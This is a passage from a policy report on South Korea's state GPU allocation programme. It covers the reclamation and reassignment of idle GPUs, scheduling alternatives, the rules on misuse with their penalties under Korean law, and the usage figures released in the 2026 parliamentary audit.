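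The usage plan adds about a month to the procedure. The extra time could be worthwhile if the company only needs to get its data ready, but would be wasted if the company had lost the engineer who was going to run the training.

This procedure works only for long allocations. Companies that applied in March 2026 could keep their GPUs until 31 July at the latest, so their allocations lasted about as long as the full procedure shown in the table. A one-month allocation would end before NIPA had a second monthly figure. For short projects, the government has to prevent underuse mainly by choosing recipients who are ready to start.

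The quickest solution would be for the company to return the GPUs itself in April, when it learns that the pictures will be late. But it has little reason to. It can't count on a refund, because the committee decides those case by case, and it would give up chips that it expects to need in the summer. Gwangju calculates refunds by the day for recipients who leave early. NIPA could go further and promise such a company GPUs later in the year, which would address the more serious worry of not having them in the summer.

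### Who gets the GPUs next

Reclaimed GPUs can go to new applicants through the rolling call, under the usual scoring. In March, the ministry expected the first GPUs for this call to come from applicants who withdrew and from changes to the ministries' projects, so the call did not depend on taking GPUs away from anyone.

Idle GPUs can also go to projects that already use theirs heavily. At the halfway check, KAIT looks for projects with a usage rate of at least 70 per cent in the previous month. It ranks them by the sum of their GPUs' usage rates, subject to expert review, and asks the highest-ranked whether they want more. Those that do receive idle GPUs as they become available. The guide doesn't make clear whether these projects get priority over new applicants.

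Ranking projects by the sum of their GPU utilisation rates favours large projects. If KAIT adds up one percentage for each GPU, a project with 128 GPUs at 70 per cent utilisation scores 8,960, while a project with 16 GPUs at 95 per cent scores 1,520. The small project uses its GPUs more fully but ranks far lower. Ranking by average utilisation would avoid this, and experts could still check whether a project needs more GPUs.

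The committee can also substitute one chip model for another in new awards, for example by providing two B200 servers instead of four H200 servers. Awards under the rolling call count as new, so an applicant who asked for H200s could receive reclaimed B200s.

Servers with equal computing power can still differ in memory. Four H200 servers have 32 GPUs with 141 gigabytes each, or about 4.5 terabytes in total. Two B200 servers have 16 GPUs with about 180 gigabytes each, or 2.9 terabytes. A training run that nearly filled the H200s would not fit on the B200s without changes, such as processing fewer examples at a time.

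### What a handover involves

The Daejeon company has to save its work before the provider cuts off its access. Training software regularly stores a checkpoint, a file with the model's parameters and the other values needed to resume training from that point. A full checkpoint for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up around 100 gigabytes, which the company could download in about 13 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

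Training data can take much longer. Gwangju gives each recipient 50 terabytes of storage as standard, and downloading all of it at the same speed would take more than four and a half days. Unless they have misused the GPUs, recipients have seven days to copy their data, including the day of the notice. That is enough time if they start promptly, but not if they first read the notice after a long weekend. The April guide for the national pool sets no such period. It should, because recipients might otherwise lose their only copy of the data.

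A sudden cut-off during a training run destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the company saves a checkpoint every four hours, it loses two hours of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours across its 16 GPUs. It loses more if it can't find other GPUs to finish the run, since a partly trained model may be useless. The committee should therefore ask how much longer the run needs. Letting a project finish its last week of training could be better than starting another project a week sooner.

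The provider then has to delete the company's files from the servers, any shared storage and backups, cancel its passwords and access keys, and check that the hardware works. Neither the April guide nor the Gwangju notice explains how or when the provider must delete data after reclamation. A company that has uploaded its customers' pictures would have good reason to ask for written confirmation of the deletion.

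Before it can start computing, the next recipient has to upload data, install software and test whether its code runs across several servers. Gwangju allows up to two weeks for this setup and tells applicants to plan for immediate use afterwards.

These delays mean that reassignment isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the Daejeon company would continue at 15 per cent, while a new recipient would reach 50 per cent after two weeks to pay and two weeks to set up. With d days left before the allocation ends, the two produce the same amount of computing when:

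0.15 × d = 0.50 × (d − 28)

Moving the GPUs with fewer than 40 days left would reduce the total amount of computing, even though the new recipient uses them more than three times as well. An existing heavy user could start much sooner because its agreement, data and software are already in place. This faster start is the best argument for the 70 per cent rule, at least towards the end of the year.

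### Fixed allocations and shared queues

Much of this work is necessary only because the national pool uses fixed allocations. In a shared queue, all users submit jobs to one pool, and the scheduler starts each job when enough GPUs are free. If the Daejeon company has nothing to run, the scheduler gives the GPUs to another user's job without needing a committee's decision.

A shared queue instead needs a rule for whose job goes first. Ai2 found this hard because, at any given moment, jobs from its roughly 150 researchers request two to three times as many GPUs as it has. Under its old system, users gave each job a priority. Each team could also protect jobs on a limited number of GPUs from preemption, in which the scheduler stops a job to make room for another. Jobs beyond the limit could run on idle GPUs but could be preempted.

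Eventually every running job had high priority, so the label no longer helped the scheduler choose between them, and jobs with a lower priority got no GPU time. Protected jobs also hindered repairs, because on-call engineers spent most of their response time negotiating with users whose jobs were running on faulty servers.

Ai2 then tried giving important projects exclusive use of some GPUs, much as South Korea does. Those GPUs sat idle between experiments while other teams waited, even though Ai2's researchers are experienced and short of GPUs. Low use in South Korea may therefore come partly from fixed allocations, in which case choosing better applicants would not entirely solve it.

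In October 2026, Ai2 described a replacement based on time budgets. Managers give each project a share of GPU time according to how valuable they expect its research to be, and the scheduler uses these shares to decide which jobs to run. Projects are therefore entitled to computing time but not to particular chips, and managers settle disagreements about which projects matter most before jobs are submitted.

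Suppose ten companies with 16 GPUs each pooled them and each received a tenth of the pool's GPU-hours. Over 30 days, each would still have 11,520 GPU-hours. The Daejeon company could spend 20 days preparing its data without using any GPUs, then use all its GPU-hours by training on 48 GPUs for ten days. With a fixed allocation, its 16 GPUs would have sat idle for those 20 days, and it would have had only those 16 for training. The pool works less well if all ten companies want to train in the last ten days of the month.

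Schedulers can also take past use into account. If two teams have equal priority and the scheduler ignores past use, one can run job after job while the other's job stays in the queue. Nvidia describes a scheduler that avoids this by tracking how much each team has used. Teams that have recently used a lot get a lower score for spare GPUs, teams that have been waiting get a higher one, and every team keeps its guaranteed share.

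A programme can also combine guaranteed GPUs with sharing. The video-generation company Runway reserves GPUs for each team's critical work but lets other jobs use them when they are idle. When a team needs its GPUs back, the scheduler interrupts those jobs. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) reports that this raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. A public pool might gain less, because Runway's teams all work for the same company.

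Sharing would be harder in the Korean pool because competing companies would use the same servers. The provider would have to separate their data and clear the hardware after every job instead of once at the end of an allocation. The GPUs also belong to data centres run by different companies, and a job can't easily move away from its data. Each provider could run its own queue, which would be less flexible but much simpler.

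Interruptions also affect some projects more than others. Someone testing small models can restart a job with little loss. A company training one large model on 16 servers needs all of them at once, so it could wait a long time to resume. A fixed allocation makes sense for such a company while it is training, but a queue would probably waste less GPU time for smaller projects.

Gwangju already uses both methods. Under its 2026 notice, roughly 40 per cent of about 90 planned places come with dedicated GPUs. The other 60 per cent use dynamic allocation, in which recipients start and release GPUs within a quota. The national pool could use a similar form of dynamic allocation for small and variable projects without changing how large projects get GPUs.

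A shared system can also deal with idle jobs automatically. *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU-pruner* (Uddin, 2026) describes a tool that scales down programs when their GPUs are idle. It is for clusters that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers. Many older tools check whether a user is logged in or how long a program has been running, so they can miss a program that does nothing. Automatic shutdown is easier to justify on a shared system, where a user who loses a GPU by mistake can rejoin the queue, than for a company that would lose its only allocation and have to apply again.

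### Whether a 20 per cent cut-off makes sense

One argument for a cut-off is that unused GPUs could go to applicants who received none. Of the ministries' 121 proposals, 69 received no GPUs, while only about half of the allocated GPUs were in use in September 2026, as Telecompaper reported. GPU time also can't be stored, so any hour the Daejeon company doesn't use in March is lost while the chip gets closer to being out of date.

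Even when other applicants are waiting for GPUs, the next recipient may not do better. Those still waiting mostly scored lower than the applicants who got GPUs, and they may have the same problems with data and staff. But a modest project that runs is worth more than a stalled one, however good, so it makes sense to move idle GPUs if somebody first checks that the next project is ready.

Many researchers would object that their work comes in bursts. They prepare data for weeks, train for a few days, and study the results before they know what to run next. Ai2 similarly says that predicting its own demand for GPUs would require knowing how experiments will turn out.

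The proposed rule allows for fairly long gaps in use. If GPUs compute for 60 per cent of the time that a job holds them, a project exceeds 20 per cent with just over ten days of work on its whole allocation in a 30-day month. It also has to fall below 20 per cent in both months to fail, so a company can spend all of March on its data and train for half of April. Only projects with longer gaps are at risk, and they would be better off with a later start date or a time budget than with idle GPUs.

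A team that needs only three GPUs still receives the minimum of 16. Even if it keeps those three busy all month, its utilisation stays below 19 per cent, so the rule would treat it as wasteful. Taking back one of its two servers would free eight GPUs and raise its utilisation to about 37 per cent. Gwangju's terms allow for partial as well as full reclamation, and NIPA's should too.

Low use can also come from a lack of skill. Spreading one training run across two servers is difficult, and a start-up may have nobody who has done it before. 남 and 한 argued that the government should look into the causes of low use. NIPA prefers applicants who already have staff and data, which would raise usage figures, but partly by leaving out the companies that need the most help. The usage plan gives NIPA a chance to find out what is wrong. If the company lacks an engineer, a few days of technical help from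 the provider could save thousands of GPU-hours, while a written plan alone might change nothing.

The most serious objection to a usage target is that it rewards people for wasting computation. In a 2011 paper on sharing computers, which Ai2 cites, Ghodsi and colleagues described a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation. Users added infinite loops to their code to keep utilisation high.

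The Daejeon company could easily do the same. It was heading for 18 per cent in April, and running an empty loop on all 16 GPUs for about 15 hours would have taken it past 20 per cent. It pays a fixed monthly fee, so the loop would cost it nothing extra. The April guide bans such programs, and this one may be easy to spot if somebody looks.

Waste that looks like research is much harder to detect. The company could train a model for twice as long as necessary, repeat an experiment whose result it already knows, or leave slow code unfixed. All of these would count as use, and a ban on fake jobs wouldn't cover them. The 70 per cent rule may tempt recipients more than the 20 per cent one, because those that reach 70 per cent can get more GPUs. Expert review helps only if the experts look at what the project produced as well as how busy its GPUs were.

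A recipient could also pass the test without faking anything. If the rule counts only two low months in a row, a project that alternates between zero and 21 per cent never triggers it, despite averaging about 10 per cent. If the rule applies only to the first two months, one month at 21 per cent would exempt the project permanently. NIPA could prevent this by using the average over any two months. A low average should lead to a discussion of the project's data, staff and results, and the committee should take the GPUs back only if another project is ready to use them.

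## Misuse of subsidised GPUs and the penalties

A Korean recipient that leaves its GPUs idle gets a notice and a chance to improve, but one that uses them for the wrong purpose can lose access before the committee has met. The April application guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서*, lists six kinds of misuse, which it defines as private use of the GPUs or any use that departs from the purpose, scope and conditions in the recipient's application and agreement.

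### What recipients may not do

Recipients may not run a profit-making service on the GPUs. Companies pay only 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, according to The Asia Business Daily, so the company in Daejeon could undercut any rival that rents its own chips. The service would also keep those GPUs from research for as long as it had customers. The programme still encourages recipients to make money eventually, by giving applicants points for commercial potential. The Daejeon company may sell its defect detector, but it must run it for customers on other GPUs.

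The guide also forbids contract work and services for outside organisations. If a car maker hired the Daejeon company to train a model, the car maker would get subsidised computing without the committee having scored its project. This rule is awkward for companies that build AI for other businesses, because a company that trains a detector on one factory's pictures and sells it to that factory has both developed a product and done a job for a client. One reasonable test is whether the company can sell the same model to anyone else.

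The third kind of misuse is unapproved computation, and the guide's example is cryptocurrency mining. Mining turns public chips and electricity into private income and requires no data or research skill, so anyone with a login could do it. It also keeps a GPU busy, so a miner would seem an excellent recipient to an operator that looked only at usage rates, and might qualify for extra GPUs under the 70 per cent rule.

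The fourth ban covers programs that raise the usage reading excessively without doing any AI work. The guide names GPU Burn, which makes a chip do pointless arithmetic at full load. Engineers use it to find faulty hardware, and a ten-minute test of a new server should be fine because it doesn't raise the reading excessively. Running it all weekend to get past a threshold falsifies the evidence the committee relies on.

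Recipients also may not transfer, sublet or resell their GPUs to, or share them with, anyone their project plan doesn't name. Larger subsidies make resale more tempting, so governments that offer them have to police it more. If the Daejeon company resold its 16 B200s at half the market price, it would probably make between 51 and 115 million won a month after paying its fee. A recipient in India would lose money on the same deal, because the state there pays at most 40 per cent of the price.

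Sharing access is harmful even without payment, because a borrowed login can let in companies in default and people under research sanctions, whom the guide excludes. The operator also no longer knows whose work is running. Partners named in the plan may use the GPUs, so a university and a company that work together can avoid the problem by applying together.

The last item covers any other use unrelated to the purpose in the application. Read strictly, it would apply to a researcher who switches to a more promising model halfway through. The guide doesn't explain how to get approval for a change of direction. It should, because research often changes course. A project that keeps to its application breaks none of the six rules, however risky the approved research may be.

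### From suspension to exclusion

The guide sets out the following steps:

1. When someone confirms misuse, the recipient loses access immediately, for example through a suspension of the service.
2. The evaluation committee decides whether to take the GPUs back for good.
3. If it does, the recipient forfeits its prepaid fee for the remaining months and can't apply again that year.
4. The programme may also exclude the recipient from later rounds.
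5. The government may impose penalties under the research laws and file a criminal complaint.

Suspension is the only step that stops the misuse, but the guide doesn't specify who confirms misuse or what standard of proof applies. It also doesn't mention a hearing before the suspension or a deadline for the committee's decision. If the committee took three weeks to clear the Daejeon company, the company would have lost 8,064 GPU-hours across 16 GPUs, and the guide has no provision for making up the time. A fixed deadline of a week or two would solve most of this.

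A quick suspension can also destroy evidence. The company's job records and customer logs may exist only on servers it can no longer reach, and the provider will want to wipe those servers for the next recipient. The provider should keep a sealed copy of these records until the case is over, since either side may need it.

Losing the fee is a weak deterrent, and it gets weaker over time. If the company has paid for eight months in advance and the committee takes the GPUs back after one month, the company forfeits 89.6 million won. After seven months it forfeits only 12.8 million, although it has had seven times as long to profit. Universities and research institutes, which received about 70 per cent of the GPUs in the first round, have no fee to lose. Neither does anyone in the free B300 trial that 최 described.

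### Penalties under the research law

For heavier penalties, the guide uses the law on state research grants. It applies Article 59 of the enforcement decree of the National R&D Innovation Act, with any changes needed for subsidised GPUs. Article 59 provides for exclusion from state research, a surcharge (a financial penalty) and recovery of misspent money. The Act caps exclusion at ten years and the surcharge at five times the research funds that the government has paid. A ministry can impose both and also recover the misspent funds.

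Exclusion may hurt a start-up more than losing its GPUs, since it applies to research programmes across all ministries. An excluded company or person can't apply for projects, help plan them or sit on the panels that judge them. The GPU programme also rejects excluded applicants.

The decree's annexes set a penalty for each offence. The science ministry's *국가연구개발사업 제재처분 가이드라인* ("Guideline on sanctions in national R&D projects") reproduces them, in an edition of April 2025 that predates this year's amendments to the law. Two offences could fit the misuse of GPUs:

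- **Deliberately breaking the agreement**, so that the ministry has to change or stop the project, brings two years' exclusion. The surcharge for an organisation equals all the government funding for the project or its current stage. For an individual it is 20 per cent of that amount.
- **Spending research funds on the wrong things** brings a penalty that rises with the amount. The exclusion is between six months and two years for up to 10 million won, and between seven and ten years for more than 500 million.

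The ministry can raise or lower either penalty by up to half. Cooperation with the investigation and minor carelessness count in the offender's favour. A second offence within five years of an earlier exclusion can lengthen the new exclusion.

Neither offence fits well, because the government lends recipients computing power and gives them no money. The surcharge is a share of government research funds already paid, so if only cash counts, the Daejeon company's surcharge is zero. If the subsidised GPU time counts, it needs a price, and the guide doesn't give one. The programme could fix this by stating in the agreement how much a GPU-hour is worth when calculating penalties.

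Universities hold most of the pool, and the guideline advises caution about penalising a non-profit institution merely because it employs the offender, unless it clearly failed to supervise them. If a student mined cryptocurrency on a professor's allocation, the student would probably face the penalty. The university would lose the GPUs and little else, so it has less reason than a company to monitor its users.

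Small companies can also avoid exclusion by closing and starting again under a new name. Under the guideline, a ministry can't exclude a new company just because an excluded person runs it, but it can if the new company is essentially the old one, with the same main assets, equipment and customers. The GPU programme partly closes this gap by also checking whether the project leader is excluded.

### The public-funds recovery law

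Under the guide, a law against improper claims on public money, in force since January 2020, also applies to matters that the programme's own funding rules don't cover. Anyone who obtains subsidies or grants through deceptive or inflated claims can face a penalty of up to five times the amount, according to Moon's *Protecting 'Naratdon'... Up to 5 Times Penalty for Fraudulent Acquisition*. In September 2024, an amendment made it a crime to receive public payments through false or inflated claims, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, as Shin & Kim explained in a summary of the change.

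This offence depends on what the company intended when it applied. If the Daejeon company already planned to run a paid service and described it as research, its application was false. If it applied honestly and only decided to run the service in September, it broke its agreement but hadn't lied to get the GPUs, and the new offence probably doesn't cover it. Cheap GPU time also may not count as a "public payment". The law covers money, goods and similar benefits given without substantial payment in return. A fee of 5 to 10 per cent is arguably not substantial, but a court would have to decide.

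Under the law, a recipient that reports itself and returns everything before the authorities send formal notice may have its surcharge reduced or waived. This could help a company whose engineer mistakenly connected a paying customer to the wrong servers.

Penalties for misusing cash subsidies may soon increase. In March 2026 the government announced plans to raise the maximum surcharge from five to eight times the amount misused and to pay informants 30 per cent of what the state recovers, according to Shin & Kim. The plan concerns state subsidies and may not cover GPU allocations, but a similar reward would suit the GPU pool because a colleague's report is more likely than usage data to reveal that someone has sold a login.

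### The right to be heard

A recipient has much clearer rights against the legal penalties than against the suspension. Under the research law, only the head of the responsible ministry can impose exclusion or a surcharge, not the committee that takes back GPUs, and a panel with no direct interest in the case must review the penalty first. Under the guideline, the ministry bears the burden of proof and must let the accused explain. The accused must hand over the records that the ministry requests.

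The ministry then notifies the recipient of the proposed penalty, and the recipient has 20 days to ask for a re-examination. The request normally goes to a committee for the protection of researchers' rights, which meets in groups of up to 13 members. The recipient can instead ask the ministry to do the review itself. The ministry must decide within 30 days of receiving the request.

If the Daejeon company received its notice on 15 January 2027, it could object until 4 February and would have a decision by 6 March. It would have to pay any surcharge within 30 days of learning of the decision. If it didn't pay, the ministry would send a reminder and could then seize its property, bank deposits or patents, as for unpaid tax. A company in financial trouble can ask to pay in instalments.

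One weakness of this procedure is that the science minister runs the GPU programme, decides the penalty and appoints the committee that reviews it. Since May 2026 the decree has barred committee members from hearing cases that involve their own organisation, which helps, but the minister still appoints them. An administrative appeal or a lawsuit offers a more independent check, but the ministry can still collect the money during a lawsuit unless a court orders it to wait.

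### A start-up that begins serving customers

Suppose the Daejeon company's agreement runs from 1 May to 31 December 2026, as before. It trains its defect detector on all 16 B200s until the end of August, as approved. In September it signs up three factories, which pay a monthly fee to have their pictures checked. It runs this service on one of its two servers and continues training on the other. KAIT finds out at the end of November.

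The first sign of misuse might be a server that is busy only during factory hours. The provider's network records might also show regular connections from three outside addresses. Neither would prove misuse, because a long test at three factories would look the same.

The proof would come from ordinary business documents. A contract promising the factories a working service, monthly invoices and a price list would show that the company was selling something. The software's settings and access logs would show that the customers' pictures went to the subsidised server rather than one the company rented elsewhere. The committee needs both kinds of evidence, because it is legal to sell the detector and to run it on the subsidised server for research. The company might supply some of the evidence itself, since it has good reason to mention paying customers in its final report, and a reviewer could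 ask where the service was running.

Eight B200s would have cost between 192 and 384 million won on the open market over the three months. The company paid 19.2 million won, so it saved between 173 and 365 million won, compared with a forfeited fee of 12.8 million won for December.

The legal penalty depends heavily on which offence the ministry chooses. The table counts the GPU subsidy at its estimated market value and leaves out any increase or reduction.

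| | Deliberate breach of the agreement | Misuse of research funds |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 2 years | More than 5 and up to 7 years |
| Basis for the surcharge | The whole subsidy from May to November | The subsidy for the one server from September |
| Surcharge on the company | 806 million to 1.7 billion won | 209 to 497 million won |
| Public announcement of the penalty | Not required | Required |

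If the ministry treated the case as misuse of funds and also recovered the subsidy for that server, the company would owe between 382 and 862 million won, a little over twice what it had saved. Penalties of that size would deter a company only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above roughly 45 per cent. For a start-up that depends on state research grants, the exclusion is probably the bigger threat.

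The company might reply that it was only testing. The guide allows "technical verification", and a detector that has never been tried on a working production line has barely been verified. Running it on last year's pictures is clearly a test. Connecting it to one factory for two weeks while human inspectors still check every part is also a test, even though the traffic looks like a service. If the factory replaces its inspectors with the detector, the company is running a service, even if the first month is free.

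A paid trial is difficult to judge because the factory may be paying for engineers to install cameras, with the model included free, or for the results. The committee could ask whether the trial had an end date, whether the company recorded the detector's accuracy, and whether the factory could have kept operating without it. The answers would count against the Daejeon company's monthly contracts.

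The guide's ban on "commercial AI service operation or inference" is ambiguous, because in the Korean "commercial" can apply to both activities or only to the first. If it applies to both, a university may run its finished model for a non-commercial experiment, but if it applies only to the first, doing so breaks the rules. The ban on fake workloads supports the more permissive reading, because it treats inference, like training, as normal AI work. The next version of the guide should make clear that inference for research is allowed, and ask applicants to list planned field tests with their dates.

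### Known cases

Documented cases of misuse in the Korean pool, or of GPUs taken back because of it, are hard to find. The programme has supplied GPUs only since March 2026, so there may have been few cases. But misuse could also go unreported. The law requires a ministry to publish a research penalty only if the exclusion lasts at least five years or the surcharge is at least three times the funds paid. A company given the standard two-year exclusion for breaking its agreement would stay below both limits, even if the ministry increased the penalty by half. The suspension does not have to be announced. NIPA could publish a yearly count of suspensions and their causes without naming anyone.

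The clearest documented case of GPU misuse in Korean public research involved chips that an institute owned and kept on its premises. A director at the Korea Food Research Institute built a cryptocurrency mining server from 12 of the institute's GPUs, according to Asia Economy's *[Exclusive] 'Precious' GPU, Poorly Managed at Research Institutes*. The director also used the institute's budget to install air conditioning and an access control system for the server. Nobody noticed for several years. Auditors from the National Research Council of Science and Technology put the loss at about 78 million won, including electricity and wear on the equipment.

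The auditors also looked at two other institutes, which had bought GPUs worth about 950 million won between 2021 and 2023 and recorded them as consumables. They found no misuse, but the institutes' records couldn't show where the GPUs were or how they were being used.

A secret mining room would be much harder to set up in the national pool, where recipients never have the hardware. Asia Economy blamed the food institute's case on missing purchase and inventory records, a problem the pool has largely solved. A recipient could still mine through its login.

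The authorities do pursue improper claims on public money in general. Asia Economy's *Recovered 129.6 Billion Won from Improper Public Fund Claims* (2026) reports that they detected 141,781 cases in 2025 and recovered 129.6 billion won. The average was about 914,000 won per case, only slightly more than the monthly fee for a single B200. Most cases evidently involve small payments, where an official can compare a claim with a record. A GPU case would involve far more money and require someone who can read server logs.

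## What the usage figures show

Most of the public evidence on how recipients use South Korea's GPUs came out in autumn 2026, around parliament's yearly audit of the ministries. It covers two programmes. Government-owned GPUs had an average usage rate of about 52 per cent in September. In a much smaller programme, which lends out GPUs that the government rents, nearly three-quarters of the chips had usage rates below 50 per cent.

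### Government-owned GPUs

Telecompaper reported that 51.8 per cent of the 10,104 GPUs allocated to 215 projects were in use in September, and called the other half "unused" in its headline. The figure came from the Korean news agency Newsis, which cited industry sources.

"In use" more likely means that the average GPU was busy for about half of the time than that about 5,230 GPUs were busy and 4,870 did nothing all month. The ministry and NIPA gave usage data to Choi Hyung-du, the leading opposition member of parliament's science and ICT committee. According to 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*, the monthly average rate rose from 26.8 per cent in March to 51.5 per cent in September. The September rate is within 0.3 points of the share of GPUs reported as in use, about 51.8 per cent, and two different measures would probably not be that close.

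If the figure is an average, NIPA can't simply collect 4,870 idle chips. The number it could reclaim depends on how use varies between projects. If every project used its GPUs 52 per cent of the time, none would fall below the 20 per cent threshold planned for 2027. If half of the GPUs ran at 94 per cent and the other half at 10 per cent, the average would be the same, but NIPA could reclaim about 5,000 GPUs.

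Compared with constant use, the pool's shortfall in September was about 3.5 million GPU-hours, worth around 11 billion won at the first purchase's cost of 3,200 won per GPU-hour. The ministry told Choi that even skilled users reach only 50 to 60 per cent utilisation. Compared with 60 per cent, the shortfall was about 600,000 GPU-hours, or 1.9 billion won.

The ministry's benchmark seems reasonable. Boston University's researchers used 54 per cent of the GPU-hours they reserved, which was 32 per cent of the university's full capacity. The comparison is rough because the Korean formula is unpublished, but it gives no reason to think Korean recipients are unusually wasteful.

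Customers who pay the full price can use their GPUs much less. 박 (2026), in *“기업 GPU 활용률 5% 불과”…엘리스·노타·래블업 등 해법 제시*, reported that companies' GPU utilisation averaged 5 per cent. The figure comes from Cast AI's analysis of about 23,000 clusters at the three largest American cloud providers. Cast AI sells software that makes cloud computing more efficient, so it benefits from alarming figures. Many of those GPUs may also be kept ready for customers' requests, which isn't necessary for training. Even so, the result suggests that higher fees alone wouldn't keep Korea's GPUs busy.

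The group of recipients changed after March, so the rise in usage since then doesn't prove that recipients got better at using their chips. The ministry allocated GPUs first to companies, universities and institutes, then to other ministries' projects in April and to the teams in the national AI model competition in August. If, for example, the competition teams held 2,200 GPUs in September and kept them 80 per cent busy, everyone else would have averaged 44 per cent.

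### Rented GPUs

Kim Woo-young, another member of the committee, obtained the figures for the rented GPUs from the ministry and NIPA. 남 and 한 reported them on 1 October.

| Operating rate | GPUs in 2025 | GPUs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 443 (71.5%) | 350 (73.2%) |
| 50% to 80% | 141 (22.7%) | 84 (17.6%) |
| 80% or more | 36 (5.8%) | 44 (9.2%) |
| Total | 620 | 478 |

These numbers look worse than the 51.8 per cent for the owned GPUs, but the bands are too wide to be sure. The 2026 average would be 16 per cent if every GPU were at the bottom of its band, and just under 60 per cent if every GPU were at the top. Taking the middle of each band gives a guess of 38 per cent for both years.

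The bands also don't show how many GPUs would fail the 2027 test if NIPA applied it here. The 350 GPUs in the lowest band could all have been at 45 per cent, in which case none would fail, or all at 5 per cent, in which case they all would. A separate band for GPUs below 20 per cent would be far more useful to parliament.

### The ministry's reply

The ministry was still checking the details, so it didn't tell Nam and Han why the rates were low. It argued that a rate is hard to judge from the number alone because rates vary so much with users' circumstances. It didn't explain how it calculates them.

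An official said that recipients held practically all of the owned GPUs and that there was no real surplus. Researchers need GPUs at different times, so an allocated chip may be idle for a while. The official distinguished this from a chip that the government has failed to allocate.

The numbers support the official's first point. According to the OECD, the pool has 8,160 B200s and 2,296 H200s for government use. In September, recipients held 7,848 of the B200s and 2,256 of the H200s, which left 352 GPUs, or 44 servers. This is about 3 per cent of the pool, and an operator could reasonably keep that many for repairs and new applicants.

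It is fair to distinguish paused chips from unallocated ones, but the distinction does little to help an applicant without GPUs. KAIT can offer an unallocated server to the next applicant straight away, while a paused one is unavailable until the recipient returns it, the committee takes it back or the allocation ends.

Temporary pauses may not explain the rented figures either. A GPU that runs at 80 per cent whenever its project is active would have to stand idle for more than three-eighths of the period to fall below 50 per cent overall. Over a month that is 11 or 12 days, which is believable for a team studying its results. Over a year it is four and a half months, which few people would call temporary. The ministry's explanation is therefore much stronger if the rates are monthly.

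### Why allocated GPUs sit idle

The evidence is strongest for delayed starts. According to 한, the first purchase took about six months to go from contract to allocation, and usage took about five more months to reach 50 per cent. Some of that time goes on preparing data and getting code to run on unfamiliar servers.

Slow starts are a bigger problem in South Korea because allocations end with the calendar year. If the company in Daejeon started in May and needed five months to reach full use, it would have only three months left at that level. If most agreements end together and new recipients start in January, the pool's usage rate may also fall every winter.

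A shortage of skilled staff is probably another reason GPUs sit idle, though the evidence is indirect. 남 and 한 cite a 2023 survey of 2,354 Korean companies with AI businesses, in which 81.9 per cent agreed that they were short of staff. The companies rated the lack of AI staff at 4.25 out of 5 as an obstacle, compared with 3.62 for the lack of computing infrastructure. But the survey predates the GPU pool and covers the whole industry, so it can't show that the recipients with idle GPUs are the ones without engineers.

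Inexperience can also lower the readings while a job is running. KoreaTechDesk, an English-language news site, describes a 2024 Microsoft Research study that found 706 problems behind low GPU use in 400 deep-learning jobs. Common ones were slow data loading, pauses to save checkpoints and work that didn't need a GPU. Fairly small changes to code or settings could solve nearly 85 per cent of the problems. If Korean recipients have similar trouble, an engineer could recover a lot of computing time without taking GPUs from anyone.

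Oversized allocations are harder to document, but the subsidy encourages them. A university unsure whether it needs 32 or 64 GPUs pays nothing either way, so it has no financial reason to ask for 32. The committee checks whether a request is reasonable, but it has to rely on the applicant's plan, since most applicants have never had this many chips before.

Each of these explanations would leave a different trace in the readings:

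| Explanation | What the readings would look like | What the released figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed start | Almost no use at first, then a sharp rise | A rising average, but with new projects joining |
| Allocation too large | Some of a project's GPUs busy, others never touched | Nothing by project |
| Research in bursts | Busy weeks followed by idle ones | Nothing by week |
| Lack of skills | Failed jobs, or low activity while jobs run | Nothing by job |
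| Faulty servers | Idle time that matches the repair records | Nothing on repairs |

KAIT monitors the owned GPUs in real time, so it could probably produce the first three rows from readings it already collects. NIPA could then choose between a later start date, a smaller allocation and technical help.

The next GPUs will show whether NIPA can shorten the slow start. It plans to bring the B300s into service in January 2027 and the Vera Rubins in March and June, 이 reported. Two of the providers are already running free trials, Elice Group for six weeks and Samsung SDS for two, so users can find problems before the full service opens. A delay would cost more this time. The second purchase works out at about 7,400 won per GPU-hour by the same calculation as the first, so leaving all 6,376 new GPUs idle for a month would waste about 34 billion won.

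### What the parliamentary audit found

Kim planned to use the October audit to ask why usage rates were low and how many GPUs the government had reclaimed and reassigned. Choi's summary after the audit, which ZDNet Korea reported on 28 October, called for a better system of allocation and reassignment but did not include the number of GPUs reclaimed. The 2027 plan in November, as 이 reported it, did not include the number either. The ministry has had the power to reclaim underused GPUs since March, when average use was 27 per cent. It may have rarely used this power, or used it without publishing the results.

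The data Choi obtained do include one large reassignment. Of the GPUs the ministry had assigned to teams in the AI model competition, 2,232 were unused before August. The ministry gave these to companies, universities and research institutes.

This was probably a planned loan rather than a penalty for underuse. After the first round of applications, DigitalToday reported that the ministry would offer industry about 3,000 unallocated GPUs. Companies that applied in March had to finish by 31 July, just before the model teams were due to start. If the 2,232 GPUs were part of that offer, nobody had to issue a warning, hear an explanation or cut off a running project.

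Filling gaps in the calendar like this can provide more GPU time than reclaiming GPUs from idle recipients. Using 2,232 GPUs for four months provides about 6.5 million GPU-hours. To get as much from reclamation, NIPA would have to take the minimum allocation of 16 GPUs from each of 100 recipients for more than five months.

Choi's main finding was that the government counts GPUs before anyone uses them. In October 2025 it announced a national total of 260,000. Private companies account for 210,000 of these, but the ministry confirmed that the companies had only announced plans and had signed no agreement with the government. The government aims to reach its own share of 50,000 in 2028.

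| What the number counts | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Government and company plans | 260,000 |
| The government's share of those plans | 50,000 |
| GPUs that the government had ordered or received | about 32,000 |
| GPUs in service, including the providers' share | about 13,100 |
| GPUs that recipients held in September | 10,104 |
| Full-time equivalent at 51.8% use | about 5,200 |

The ministry had put the government's secured total at about 35,000 GPUs by counting newer chips that had not yet arrived as the equivalent number of B200s. On the day of its own audit, NIPA also stressed purchases. *NIPA "올해 GPU 1.9만장 확보…국산 AI 반도체 상용화 지원"* (이, 2026) led with the government's aim of securing 19,000 GPUs during the year.

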